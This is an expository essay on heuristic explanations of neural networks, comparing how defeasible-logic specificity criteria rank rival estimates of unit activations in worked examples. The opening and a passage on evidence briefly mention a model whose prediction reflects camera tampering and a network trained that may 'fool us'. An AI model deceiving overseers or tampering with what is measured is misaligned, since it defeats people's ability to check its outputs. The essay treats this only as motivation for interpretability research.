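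Such explanations might also help us elicit what a model knows. For example, they might distinguish a model that predicts a smiling face on camera because someone will be smiling from one that predicts it because someone will tamper with the camera. This application is still remote. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, work on recognizing when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons has mostly been set aside for now.

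### Two units in a later layer

A unit in a later layer counts as active when the sum it receives is positive. How often are two such units both active? Suppose each sum has mean 0 and variance 1, where variance measures the spread around the mean.

The independence explanation depends on the presumptions that each sum has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that the two sums are independent. A Gaussian with mean 0 is symmetric about 0, so each unit is active half the time, and both are active 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. The Gaussian presumption is necessary because a sum that equals 2 a fifth of the time and −1/2 otherwise also has mean 0 and variance 1, but is positive only a fifth of the time.

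The Gaussian explanation uses one more piece of information, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between the two sums. It presumes the sums are jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted combination of them follows a bell curve. The probability that both units are active is then 1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/(2π) = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

We can derive this number geometrically by writing the sums as U and 0.5U + √0.75 V, where U and V are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each unit is active on one side of a line through the origin. With a correlation of 0.5, both are active in a 120° wedge, which is a third of the circle. With a correlation of 0, the wedge shrinks to 90°, or a quarter.

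Christiano and colleagues justify the joint Gaussian as a default because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, which roughly means that it adds the least information beyond those. Also, if the sums deviate from a joint Gaussian, we don't know which way the estimate should move.

Further information can overturn both estimates. Suppose each of the two units adds two outputs of the previous layer and divides the sum by √2, and the units share one of these outputs. If the three outputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the scaled sums have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, as before. Suppose we then learn that the outputs are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1. A unit is active only if both of its outputs are +1, so both units are active only if all three outputs are +1, which happens 1/8 of the time. The Gaussian explanation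 was based on more information than the independence explanation, but its estimate was further off.

Christiano and colleagues quote a rule for such cases from the mathematician Terence Tao. If we know what causes a correlation and suspect no other causes, we should presume that the events are independent given that cause. Here the cause is the shared output. When it is +1, each unit is active half the time, so both are active a quarter of the time. When it is −1, neither is active. Averaging the two cases gives 1/8, the correct answer.

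### The translation

We can now write both explanations in the form used for Edna and Fred. We construct this translation from Christiano and colleagues' definitions and those of the specificity criteria; Christiano and colleagues do not propose it themselves.

| Part of a heuristic explanation | Part of a defeasible argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and the laws of probability | General knowledge | Probabilities of independent events multiply |
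| Weights and measured input statistics | Evidence | The numbers from which we calculate means and variances |
| Presumed independence or Gaussian shape | Defaults | "The two sums are normally independent" |
| Statements about activations | Intermediate claims | "The two sums are jointly Gaussian" |
| Incompatible estimates | Conflict | 1/4 and 1/3 |

To keep the example short, we start with the means and variances instead of the weights behind them. Let "moments" stand for the fact that both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and "correlation" for the fact that the estimated correlation is 0.5. The rules are:

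- moments → independent: the sums are normally independent Gaussians.
- independent ⇒ quarter: if so, both units are active 1/4 of the time.
- moments ∧ correlation → gaussian: the sums are normally jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.5.
- gaussian ⇒ third: if so, both units are active 1/3 of the time.
- quarter ⇒ ¬third: the two answers exclude each other.

Each explanation becomes an argument with a single default. The calculations that lead to 1/4 and 1/3 are strict, so they belong to neither argument. The intermediate claim is "independent" in one argument and "gaussian" in the other, and neither claim implies the other.

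The presumption of independence applies when we know nothing about how two quantities are related. We leave this ignorance out of the rule's conditions because it isn't a fact about the network, and the arrow → already allows for it, as it does in every default. But a default with no conditions would be a presumption in García and Simari's sense, and specificity works badly for presumptions. We therefore give the rule the condition "moments", which is reasonable because we need estimates of two probabilities before we can multiply them.

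### What counts as evidence?

Weights count as evidence because training could have produced different ones, while the laws of arithmetic hold for every network. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction, since their estimator uses the weights of one network and they average over random weights only to measure the estimator's error. If we treated the weights as general knowledge, we would compare the explanations only in situations that this one network could produce.

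The correlation is harder to classify. By the laws of probability, independent quantities with finite variances have a correlation of 0. If the evidence includes a correlation of 0.5, the independence explanation contradicts what we know for certain. Poole's system and defeasible logic programming then exclude it before any comparison, as they exclude the argument that the goalie Oli kicks. The rules above avoid this because "correlation" means only that the correlation was estimated at 0.5, and the estimate could be wrong.

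We could obtain such an estimate by running the network on a thousand inputs and measuring both sums, but the Alignment Research Center overview rules this out for the kind of explanation it describes. It says we should not assume that two units are correlated in general just because they are correlated on a hundred samples. The overview does allow us to learn about the inputs from samples, because we cannot calculate how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It treats the two cases differently because training has optimized the network to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but has not optimized the outside world in this way.

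By this standard, the correlation must come from a calculation like the one with the shared output, so it is an intermediate claim instead of evidence. If the calculation merely presumes that the previous layer's outputs are uncorrelated, the Gaussian explanation contains another default, which an opponent could attack.

### How far apart must two estimates be to conflict?

"Edna flies" and "Edna does not fly" contradict each other, but two different numerical estimates may not. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% in the morning and at 60% in the afternoon has learned something in between, and each forecast may have been right given the information at the time. The estimates 1/4 and 1/3 conflict only if we read them as claims about how often both units are actually active.

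If we read estimates as exact claims, even negligible differences become conflicts. For example, Wu and colleagues use an infinite series as their general formula for covariances. We can apply it to the two units with a function that is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise. The first term gives an estimate of about 0.330, and the whole series gives 1/3. These would count as rival claims, although the first is only an approximation of the second.

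We could instead say that two estimates conflict if they differ by more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, 1/4 and 1/3 conflict, but both are compatible with 0.29, so we can't sort the estimates into groups that agree. We could also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether both units are active more than 30% of the time. Opposite answers clearly contradict each other, but the choice of threshold then determines which explanations compete.

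Christiano and colleagues face a similar problem when they require an estimate to stay close to a given value. They set the tolerance according to how much we think further valid arguments should be able to change the estimate. For the cryptographic function SHA-256, arguments that change the probability of a particular output by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. We can set a tolerance this way only if we already know something about the subject.

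### Which strict derivations count as carried out?

The specificity criteria use everything that the strict rules imply, which can be far too much for a network. If the inputs consist of 100 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the weights and the laws of arithmetic determine exactly how often both units are active. We could calculate this frequency by running the network on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, but that is infeasible. If we count the frequency as derived anyway, any explanation that gives a different answer contradicts strict knowledge, and the defaults become unnecessary.

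We therefore have to limit the strict rules to derivations that someone has carried out. We can restrict each explanation to the calculations made for it. The independence explanation then remains acceptable even if a calculation from the weights, made for the rival explanation, shows that the correlation is exactly 0.5. If we instead pool the calculations, that result applies to both explanations and refutes the presumption of independence.

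Pooling fits a heuristic estimator better, since the estimator receives all the arguments together. It also fits the Alignment Research Center's requirement that an estimator may use only the structure it has been shown or has worked out within its time limit. But pooling makes the result depend on how much work people have done, so a new calculation can remove an explanation from the comparison even though the network hasn't changed.

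### Merging arguments instead of choosing between them

Christiano and colleagues want to merge arguments into an estimate that uses the information in all of them, rather than rank the arguments and choose one. They consider merging them one of the main difficulties in building an estimator.

One example is a network of points with weighted one-way links. A round trip visits every point exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. We want the total weight of all round trips. We can estimate it from the average weight of all links. We can estimate it more accurately from the links that leave each point, or from the links that arrive at each point, but these two estimates can be very different.

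Suppose that all weights are positive and that the simple estimate is 100, the estimate from outgoing links is 50 and the estimate from incoming links is 40. The two link estimates correct the simple one by factors of 0.5 and 0.4. Christiano and colleagues presume that these corrections are independent, so we multiply them and get a merged estimate of 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. (Their printed formula contains an extra factor, which can't be right, because when all weights are equal the three estimates are exact and merging them should change nothing.) The merged estimate is lower than both link estimates, so a method that chooses one of them could not have produced it.

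When a few links have very large weights, merging can do worse than the simple estimate. Christiano and colleagues respond by finding a connection they had missed. Their calculation allows the same link to occur twice, which rules out a round trip from both points of view at once. Correcting for this usually improves the estimate.

For circuits built from additions and multiplications, they describe a simple way to merge arguments automatically. An argument is a list of pairs whose covariance the estimator should track, with all other covariances presumed to be 0. The estimator merges arguments by combining their lists. For the two units, the independence explanation has an empty list and the Gaussian explanation has the one pair, so the combined list contains that pair and the merged estimate is 1/3. The estimator doesn't need to compare the explanations, because one gives a number for a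 covariance that the other only presumes to be 0.

This method can contradict strict knowledge. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody has listed the pair X and Z, the estimator sets their covariance to 0 by default and calculates that the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Defeasible logic programming would reject an argument that leads to such a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with replacing the negative number with 0, because this throws away the information behind it. In this case they prefer to presume a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average positive, but they have no efficient method that works in general.

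They also suggest a way to score explanations, though not to decide between conflicting estimates. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the explanation assigns to the phenomenon, minus the length of the explanation. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If we presume its outputs are like coin tosses, this has probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the score without any explanation is −1,024 in base 2. Checking every input makes the claim certain but takes 1,024 steps, so the score doesn't improve. A proof with 50 steps would score −50.

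Christiano and colleagues consider this formula too crude because some steps are more surprising than others. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* develops the idea with a worked example. Such a score requires a phenomenon we already know about. We could use it to compare two explanations of why both units are active a third of the time, but not to decide whether to expect 1/3 or 1/4 before anyone has observed the network.

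Merging also fails when someone chooses the arguments to mislead. If a quantity is a sum of many terms, a person who points out only the positive ones can push the estimate far too high. Having two opponents take turns doesn't fix this. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, the average is 0, but each argument for a higher total moves the estimate twice as far as each argument for a lower one, so the estimate rises as the debate continues. Christiano and colleagues conclude that we would also have to consider how someone selected the arguments, which an estimator can't do if its only input is the arguments.

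## Which criterion can rank explanations with different intermediate claims?

Christiano and colleagues have no general method for merging explanations, so we may still want to choose between two of them. Whether a specificity criterion can do this depends mostly on how the intermediate claims relate to each other and to the evidence. We test this on five patterns, using Simari and Loui's relation, CP1 and conditional entailment, which all come from work on everyday reasoning. We derived the verdicts below from the published definitions, except where we credit someone else.

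For Simari and Loui's relation, we list the minimal situations that activate each explanation. These situations may contain anything the rules derive. For CP1, a situation may contain only what follows strictly from the facts. For conditional entailment, we work out which defaults must rank below which, then check whether the output is the same under every admissible order.

### A finer claim against a coarser one

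When we wrote the two-unit example as rules, we included the estimated correlation in the evidence. All three criteria then prefer the Gaussian explanation, because it needs both the moments and the correlation, while the independence explanation needs only the moments. But the Alignment Research Center wants such a correlation to come from a calculation, so we can instead start from the weights and treat the statistics as intermediate claims.

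Let "moments" again mean that both sums have mean 0 and variance 1. Let "covariances" mean that they also have correlation 0.5. To keep the rules short, each default includes the calculation that follows it:

- covariances ⇒ moments
- weights → moments
- weights → covariances
- moments → ¬third: presuming independence, both units are active 1/4 of the time, not 1/3.
- covariances → third: presuming a joint Gaussian, both are active 1/3 of the time.

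We can call the two sides the variance explanation and the covariance explanation.

Under Simari and Loui's relation, the covariance explanation has two minimal activation sets, {weights} and {covariances}. Both sets also activate the variance explanation, since the covariances strictly imply the moments. But {moments} activates only the variance explanation, so the covariance explanation is strictly more specific.

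Conditional entailment gives the same result. If we know only the covariances, the default from "moments" to "¬third" conflicts with the default from "covariances" to "third", so the "moments" default must rank lower. If we know only the weights, these two defaults together rule out the covariances, so one of them must rank below the default from "weights" to "covariances". Since the "moments" default is the lower of the two, it must rank below that default by transitivity. We therefore give up the "moments" default first in every admissible order, and accept 1/3.

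Under CP1 the explanations tie, because only "weights" follows strictly from the facts and it activates both. This tie is harder to defend than the tie about Fred's job, where only a default linked students to adults. Here the inclusion is strict, since any two sums with these covariances have these moments. CP1 does not reflect this inclusion because neither claim follows strictly from the weights. CP2 has the same problem.

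The tie disappears if we can calculate the variances from the weights without presuming anything. "Moments" then follows strictly from the facts and activates only the variance explanation, so CP1 also ranks the covariance explanation higher.

### Unrelated claims, with more evidence on one side

In many cases, neither explanation's intermediate claim implies the other's. Suppose we want to know whether a unit is active often, meaning on more than 30% of inputs. In one explanation, we presume that all the outputs arriving at the unit have the same positive average, and use the last layer's weights to estimate that their weighted sum is negative on average. In the other, we also use the previous layer's weights, and estimate that the sum varies widely.

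- last → negative
- negative → ¬often
- last ∧ previous → wide
- wide → often

These rules have the same form as Wirth and Stolzenburg's Example 20, the earlier pair of arguments that pass through c₁ and c₂. A Poole-type relation leaves that pair incomparable, but Wirth and Stolzenburg find that CP1 prefers the argument that uses both facts.

For the unit, the spread explanation has the minimal activation sets {last, previous} and {wide}, and the mean explanation has {last} and {negative}. Simari and Loui's relation can't rank them, because {wide} doesn't activate the mean explanation and {last} doesn't activate the spread explanation. CP1 excludes {wide} and {negative}, because only defaults support those statements. Of the remaining sets, {last, previous} activates both explanations and {last} activates only the mean explanation, so the spread explanation is more specific under CP1.

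Conditional entailment puts only one constraint on the order. If we know only the weights of the two layers, the other three defaults together imply that the sum does not vary widely, so at least one of them must rank below the default that leads to "wide". We conclude that the unit is not often active if the default from "wide" to "often" ranks lowest, and that it is often active if the default from "negative" to "¬often" ranks lowest. We therefore accept "wide" under every admissible order, but whether the unit is often active remains undecided.

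It is not clear that CP1 should rank one explanation above the other here. Suppose the sum has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 4. With a mean of −1, the unit is active on about 40% of inputs, and with a mean of −4, on about 16%. The sum is negative on average and varies widely in both cases, but the answers differ. The answer depends on how large the mean is compared with the spread, which neither explanation gives.

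### Unrelated claims from the same evidence

CP1's preference also depends on how finely we divide the evidence. Suppose we record all the weights as a single fact, so that one default leads from "weights" to "negative" and another from "weights" to "wide". The explanations are then tied under CP1, even though the network and the calculations haven't changed.

The two arguments are still incomparable under Simari and Loui's relation, because {negative} activates only one of them and {wide} activates only the other. Conditional entailment also doesn't settle the output, just as it didn't for Fred when the argument that he has no job used "busy" as an intermediate claim.

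But it does accept both intermediate claims. Each default that starts from the weights must rank above at least one of the two defaults about the output, so we never have to give up that default. Defeasible logic programming also accepts both claims, because nothing attacks them.

Suppose somebody builds a merged explanation by combining the estimated mean and spread, calculating that the unit is active on 40% of inputs, and adding the default negative ∧ wide → often. Simari and Loui's relation ranks the merged explanation above the mean explanation, because every situation that activates the merged explanation also activates the mean explanation, but {negative} activates only the mean explanation. The merged result also follows under conditional entailment. Under CP1 the two explanations tie, since both start from the weights. A specificity criterion can thus rank a merged explanation higher,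 but only after somebody has constructed it.

### Unrelated claims that we have measured

Suppose we run the network and measure the mean and spread of the sum, so "negative" and "wide" are facts. The Alignment Research Center would not allow this for units inside a network. Each explanation now needs only one default. As with Dick the Quaker and Republican, each explanation applies in situations where the other does not, so they are incomparable under Simari and Loui's relation and under CP1. Conditional entailment reaches no conclusion about the output because nothing requires either default to rank below the other.

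CP1 thus ranks the two explanations as tied when both claims come from the same weights, but as incomparable when we have measured both claims. The difference matters if we add a third explanation that starts from the weights and also uses input statistics. If the first two are tied, the third beats both. If we have measured both claims and the third explanation uses "negative" and the input statistics, it beats only the mean explanation.

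Measuring a claim can also remove an explanation's advantage. When the spread explanation used the weights of two layers and the mean explanation used those of one, CP1 preferred the spread explanation. If a measurement now confirms that the sum varies widely, the spread explanation can start from that fact without using any weights. The two explanations then become incomparable, even though the measurement only confirmed the spread explanation's intermediate claim.

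### A direct estimate against a longer one

Suppose a direct estimate uses a rule of thumb to go from the weights to the conclusion that the unit is not often active, while the opposing explanation goes from the weights to "wide" and then to "often". These rules have the same form as the three defaults about Fred, so the results are the same. The direct estimate is preferred under Simari and Loui's relation because {wide} activates only the longer explanation. It is also preferred under conditional entailment because the default from "wide" to "often" must rank lowest. The two explanations are tied under CP1.

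The table gives the winner for each pattern, or the reason why there is none.

| Pattern | Simari and Loui | CP1 | Conditional entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim strictly implies the other, same evidence | finer claim | tied | finer claim |
| Unrelated claims, more evidence on one side | incomparable | more evidence | open |
| Unrelated claims, same evidence | incomparable | tied | open |
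| Unrelated claims, both measured | incomparable | incomparable | open |
| Direct estimate against a longer explanation | direct estimate | tied | direct estimate |

Simari and Loui's relation and conditional entailment rank one explanation above the other in the same two patterns, and CP1 does so only in a third pattern. None of the three can rank unrelated intermediate claims if both come from the same evidence or if we have measured both.

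### Winning by leaving out a step

For explanations of networks, preferring the direct estimate can reward people for showing less of their reasoning.

When the mean and spread explanations both start from the same weights, neither wins. But if the mean explanation omits the mean and replaces its two defaults with the single default weights → ¬often, it becomes a direct estimate and wins under both Simari and Loui's relation and conditional entailment. This change adds no evidence and makes the explanation harder to check.

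If the opponent also leaves out the intermediate claim, the remaining defaults are weights → ¬often and weights → often. These are tied under Simari and Loui's relation. Under conditional entailment, each would have to rank below the other, so no admissible order exists.

The same problem affects layer-by-layer calculations, such as the method of Wu and colleagues. If we write the presumption at each layer as a separate default, the explanation for a network with four hidden layers has intermediate claims at all four. A one-step guess from the same weights would rank above that explanation, however good the calculation is.

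It makes sense to prefer the direct estimate if it comes from experience with networks whose weights are like these. It would then be more relevant than a general rule about units with widely varying sums, just as a rule about students is more relevant to Fred than a rule about adults. But an unsupported guess can have the same form, so a criterion that uses only the rules can't distinguish the guess from the informed estimate. CP1 avoids this problem because it ignores intermediate claims that only defaults support.

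### Winning by adding an irrelevant condition

An author can also win by adding an irrelevant condition. Suppose one default leads from "weights" to "often". The opponent notices that the network's file name begins with M and writes a default from "weights" and "name" to "¬often".

All three criteria rank the default that mentions the file name above the one that doesn't. Under Simari and Loui's relation and CP1, {weights, name} activates both explanations, while {weights} activates only the one without the file name. Under conditional entailment, the default without the file name must rank lower because it conflicts with the other default when we know only the weights and the name.

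Adding an irrelevant condition to a default can also stop a finer explanation from being preferred to a coarser one. Suppose we add "name" to the conditions of the default from "moments" to "¬third" in the two-unit example. Then neither {weights} nor {covariances} activates the variance explanation, so Simari and Loui's relation no longer prefers the covariance explanation and the two become incomparable. Conditional entailment no longer has to rank the default from "moments" lower, and leaves the output open. The two explanations were tied under CP1, but it now prefers the variance explanation because that explanation uses an additional fact.

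Wirth and Stolzenburg describe a similar conflict between two reasons for preferring an argument. In their Example 17, one argument needs the condition of a strict rule, while its rival needs only the rule's conclusion but also uses a separate fact. Neither CP1 nor the older relation can rank the two arguments, which Wirth and Stolzenburg consider appropriate. That seems reasonable when the separate fact is relevant, but an irrelevant fact such as the file name also prevents a ranking.

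An extra condition gives no advantage if it follows from the others by general knowledge, as in the example with p, q and s. Wirth and Stolzenburg point out that it also gives no advantage if it is itself part of the general knowledge, because it then holds in every situation we consider. We could therefore declare the file name general knowledge. But somebody would have to decide by hand that it is irrelevant, and conditional entailment would then treat the two defaults as contradictory.

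Without such a decision, the opponents could keep adding conditions without learning anything about how often the unit is active. An author who copies "name" and adds "the file is older than a year" wins again. If the author adds the file's age without copying "name", the explanations are incomparable. When both defaults list every available fact, the explanations are tied under Simari and Loui's relation and CP1, and no admissible order exists under conditional entailment.

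The file name would not count under Pollock's rule, just as the almanac's Friday did not. But to apply that rule, we would need to know how the estimate depends on each condition, and we can't learn this from the form of the rules.

### When CP1 only compares sets of facts

Theorem 5 of Wirth and Stolzenburg shows why CP1 is especially easy to influence by adding conditions. It covers programs in which no strict rule has a condition, so every step from one statement to another uses a default. In these programs, each minimal argument has exactly one minimal activation set, which consists of the facts of the case that appear as conditions in the argument's defaults and are not already general knowledge.

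The proof depends on minimality. A minimal argument contains no unnecessary defaults, so its derivation uses every default in it, and none of them derives something we already know. If we follow the derivation down from the conclusion, each branch therefore ends at a fact or at a default without conditions. Since there are no strict rules to replace one fact with another, the argument needs every fact that these branches reach.

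We can then compare two defeasible arguments under CP1 just by listing the facts each uses. If one list contains the other, the argument with the longer list is strictly more specific. If the lists are identical, the arguments are tied, and if each list contains a fact that the other lacks, they are incomparable. The number of steps and the intermediate claims don't matter. CP1's results for the last four patterns in the table follow from these lists.

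This makes the comparison easy once we have the arguments, but it gives strange results for networks if we treat every weight as a separate fact. An explanation that uses all the weights beats any that uses only some of them, regardless of how it uses them. Two explanations that each use a weight the other omits are incomparable, even if they share thousands of weights and one of the extra weights is close to zero.

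To satisfy the theorem's condition, we would also have to write all our arithmetic as defaults. A multiplication would then have the same status as a presumption of independence. In the two-unit example, "covariances" would lead to "moments" only by default. The situation {covariances} would no longer activate the variance explanation, so Simari and Loui's relation would no longer prefer the covariance explanation. Conditional entailment would still prefer it, for the same reason that it prefers the direct argument about Fred.

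The theorem still allows defaults without conditions. In Corollary 10, Wirth and Stolzenburg consider what happens when all starting points are defaults. There are no facts of the case, and every strict rule has a condition, so nothing follows strictly. The only situation left to compare is the empty one, which activates every argument, so all arguments tie under both CP1 and CP2.

An author could be too careful and write the stored weights and input statistics as defaults instead of facts, because the weights might be rounded and the statistics come from a sample. CP1 then couldn't rank any two explanations, however much information each one used.

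The other criteria do no better in this case. Simari and Loui's relation can't distinguish arguments that rest only on presumptions, although Stolzenburg and colleagues think it should when one argument's presumptions are a proper subset of the other's.

If the explanations conflict, the whole set of rules is inconsistent under conditional entailment. A default without conditions describes what holds in the most normal situations, so all the starting points hold there. The remaining defaults would have to hold there too, making both conflicting outputs true. No ranking can fit such rules, so no admissible order exists. We can compare the explanations only if we take some of the evidence as given.

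### The size of the error

None of the three criteria depends on how far an estimate is from the correct value. When the correlation is part of the evidence, they all rank 1/3 above 1/4, even in the coin-toss case, where 1/4 is closer to the truth. The ranking would also be the same if the Gaussian explanation's conclusion were that both units are active 90% of the time, because its conditions would not have changed.

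In Lukasiewicz's version of conditional entailment, defaults give a range for a conditional probability. In his example, the default that between 90% and 95% of birds fly ranks below the default that at most 5% of penguins fly.

We can try the same approach with the two units. Suppose one default says that, given the moments, both units are active between 22% and 28% of the time, and another says that, given the covariances, the range is 30% to 36%. No frequency lies in both ranges, so the defaults conflict and the one about moments must rank lower. If we widen its range to 20–35%, both defaults can hold and neither has to rank lower. The numbers therefore determine whether the defaults conflict, but once they do, the size of the gap between the ranges does not affect the order.

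Another approach is to give each default a strength. *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013) notes that strengths are not easy to add to conditional entailment, because its priorities show only that one default ranks below another. In *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, Goldszmidt and Pearl extend System Z to System Z⁺, which allows rules with different levels of firmness from the start.

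Eiter and Lukasiewicz define a default's priority as its strength plus the rank of the least surprising situation that follows it. As in System Z, a situation's rank is one higher than the highest priority among the defaults it violates. Suppose we have measured both the mean and the spread, and give the default from "negative" strength 1 and the default from "wide" strength 2. Their priorities are also 1 and 2. If the unit is often active, the situation violates only the default from "negative", so its rank is 2. If the unit is not often active, the situation violates the default from "wide", so its rank is 3. System Z⁺ therefore concludes that the unit is often active, whereas our three criteria could not decide.

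But even when defaults have strengths, an irrelevant condition can decide which one wins. Suppose the default from "weights" to "often" has strength 5, and the opposing default, which also mentions the file name, has strength 0, the lowest possible. The first default has priority 5, since a network with another file name can follow it without violating either default. Any network that follows the second default violates the first and therefore has rank 6, so the second default gets priority 0 + 6 = 6. For a network whose file name begins with M, being often active has rank 7 and not being often active has rank 6, so the second default still wins.

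We also need a way to set the strengths. If we set them by hand, we are no longer judging the explanations from the rules alone. We could instead set them according to how accurate each kind of presumption has been in the past, but then we need networks for which we already know the correct answers.

### Ranking the answers of a question-answering system

*The RatioLog Project* (2015) applies specificity to the output of a working system, although it doesn't explain a neural network. Question-answering systems such as LogAnswer usually find several candidate answers, and Wirth and Stolzenburg mention specificity as one possible way to choose among them.

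The project pairs each candidate answer with its derivation to form an argument. The rules come from checks by the theorem prover Hyper and represent the Wikipedia page where the system found the candidate and the linguistic knowledge it used. The project then uses activation sets to sort the arguments by specificity. According to *The RatioLog Project*, this ordering can compare more arguments in practice than Poole's original relation.

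The theorem prover produces derivations in which each step is already a rule. We had to construct such a derivation by hand for the two units. The prover's derivations connect an answer to a text, but an explanation of a network's output would have to connect the output to the network's weights. Its author would still have to sort the steps by hand.
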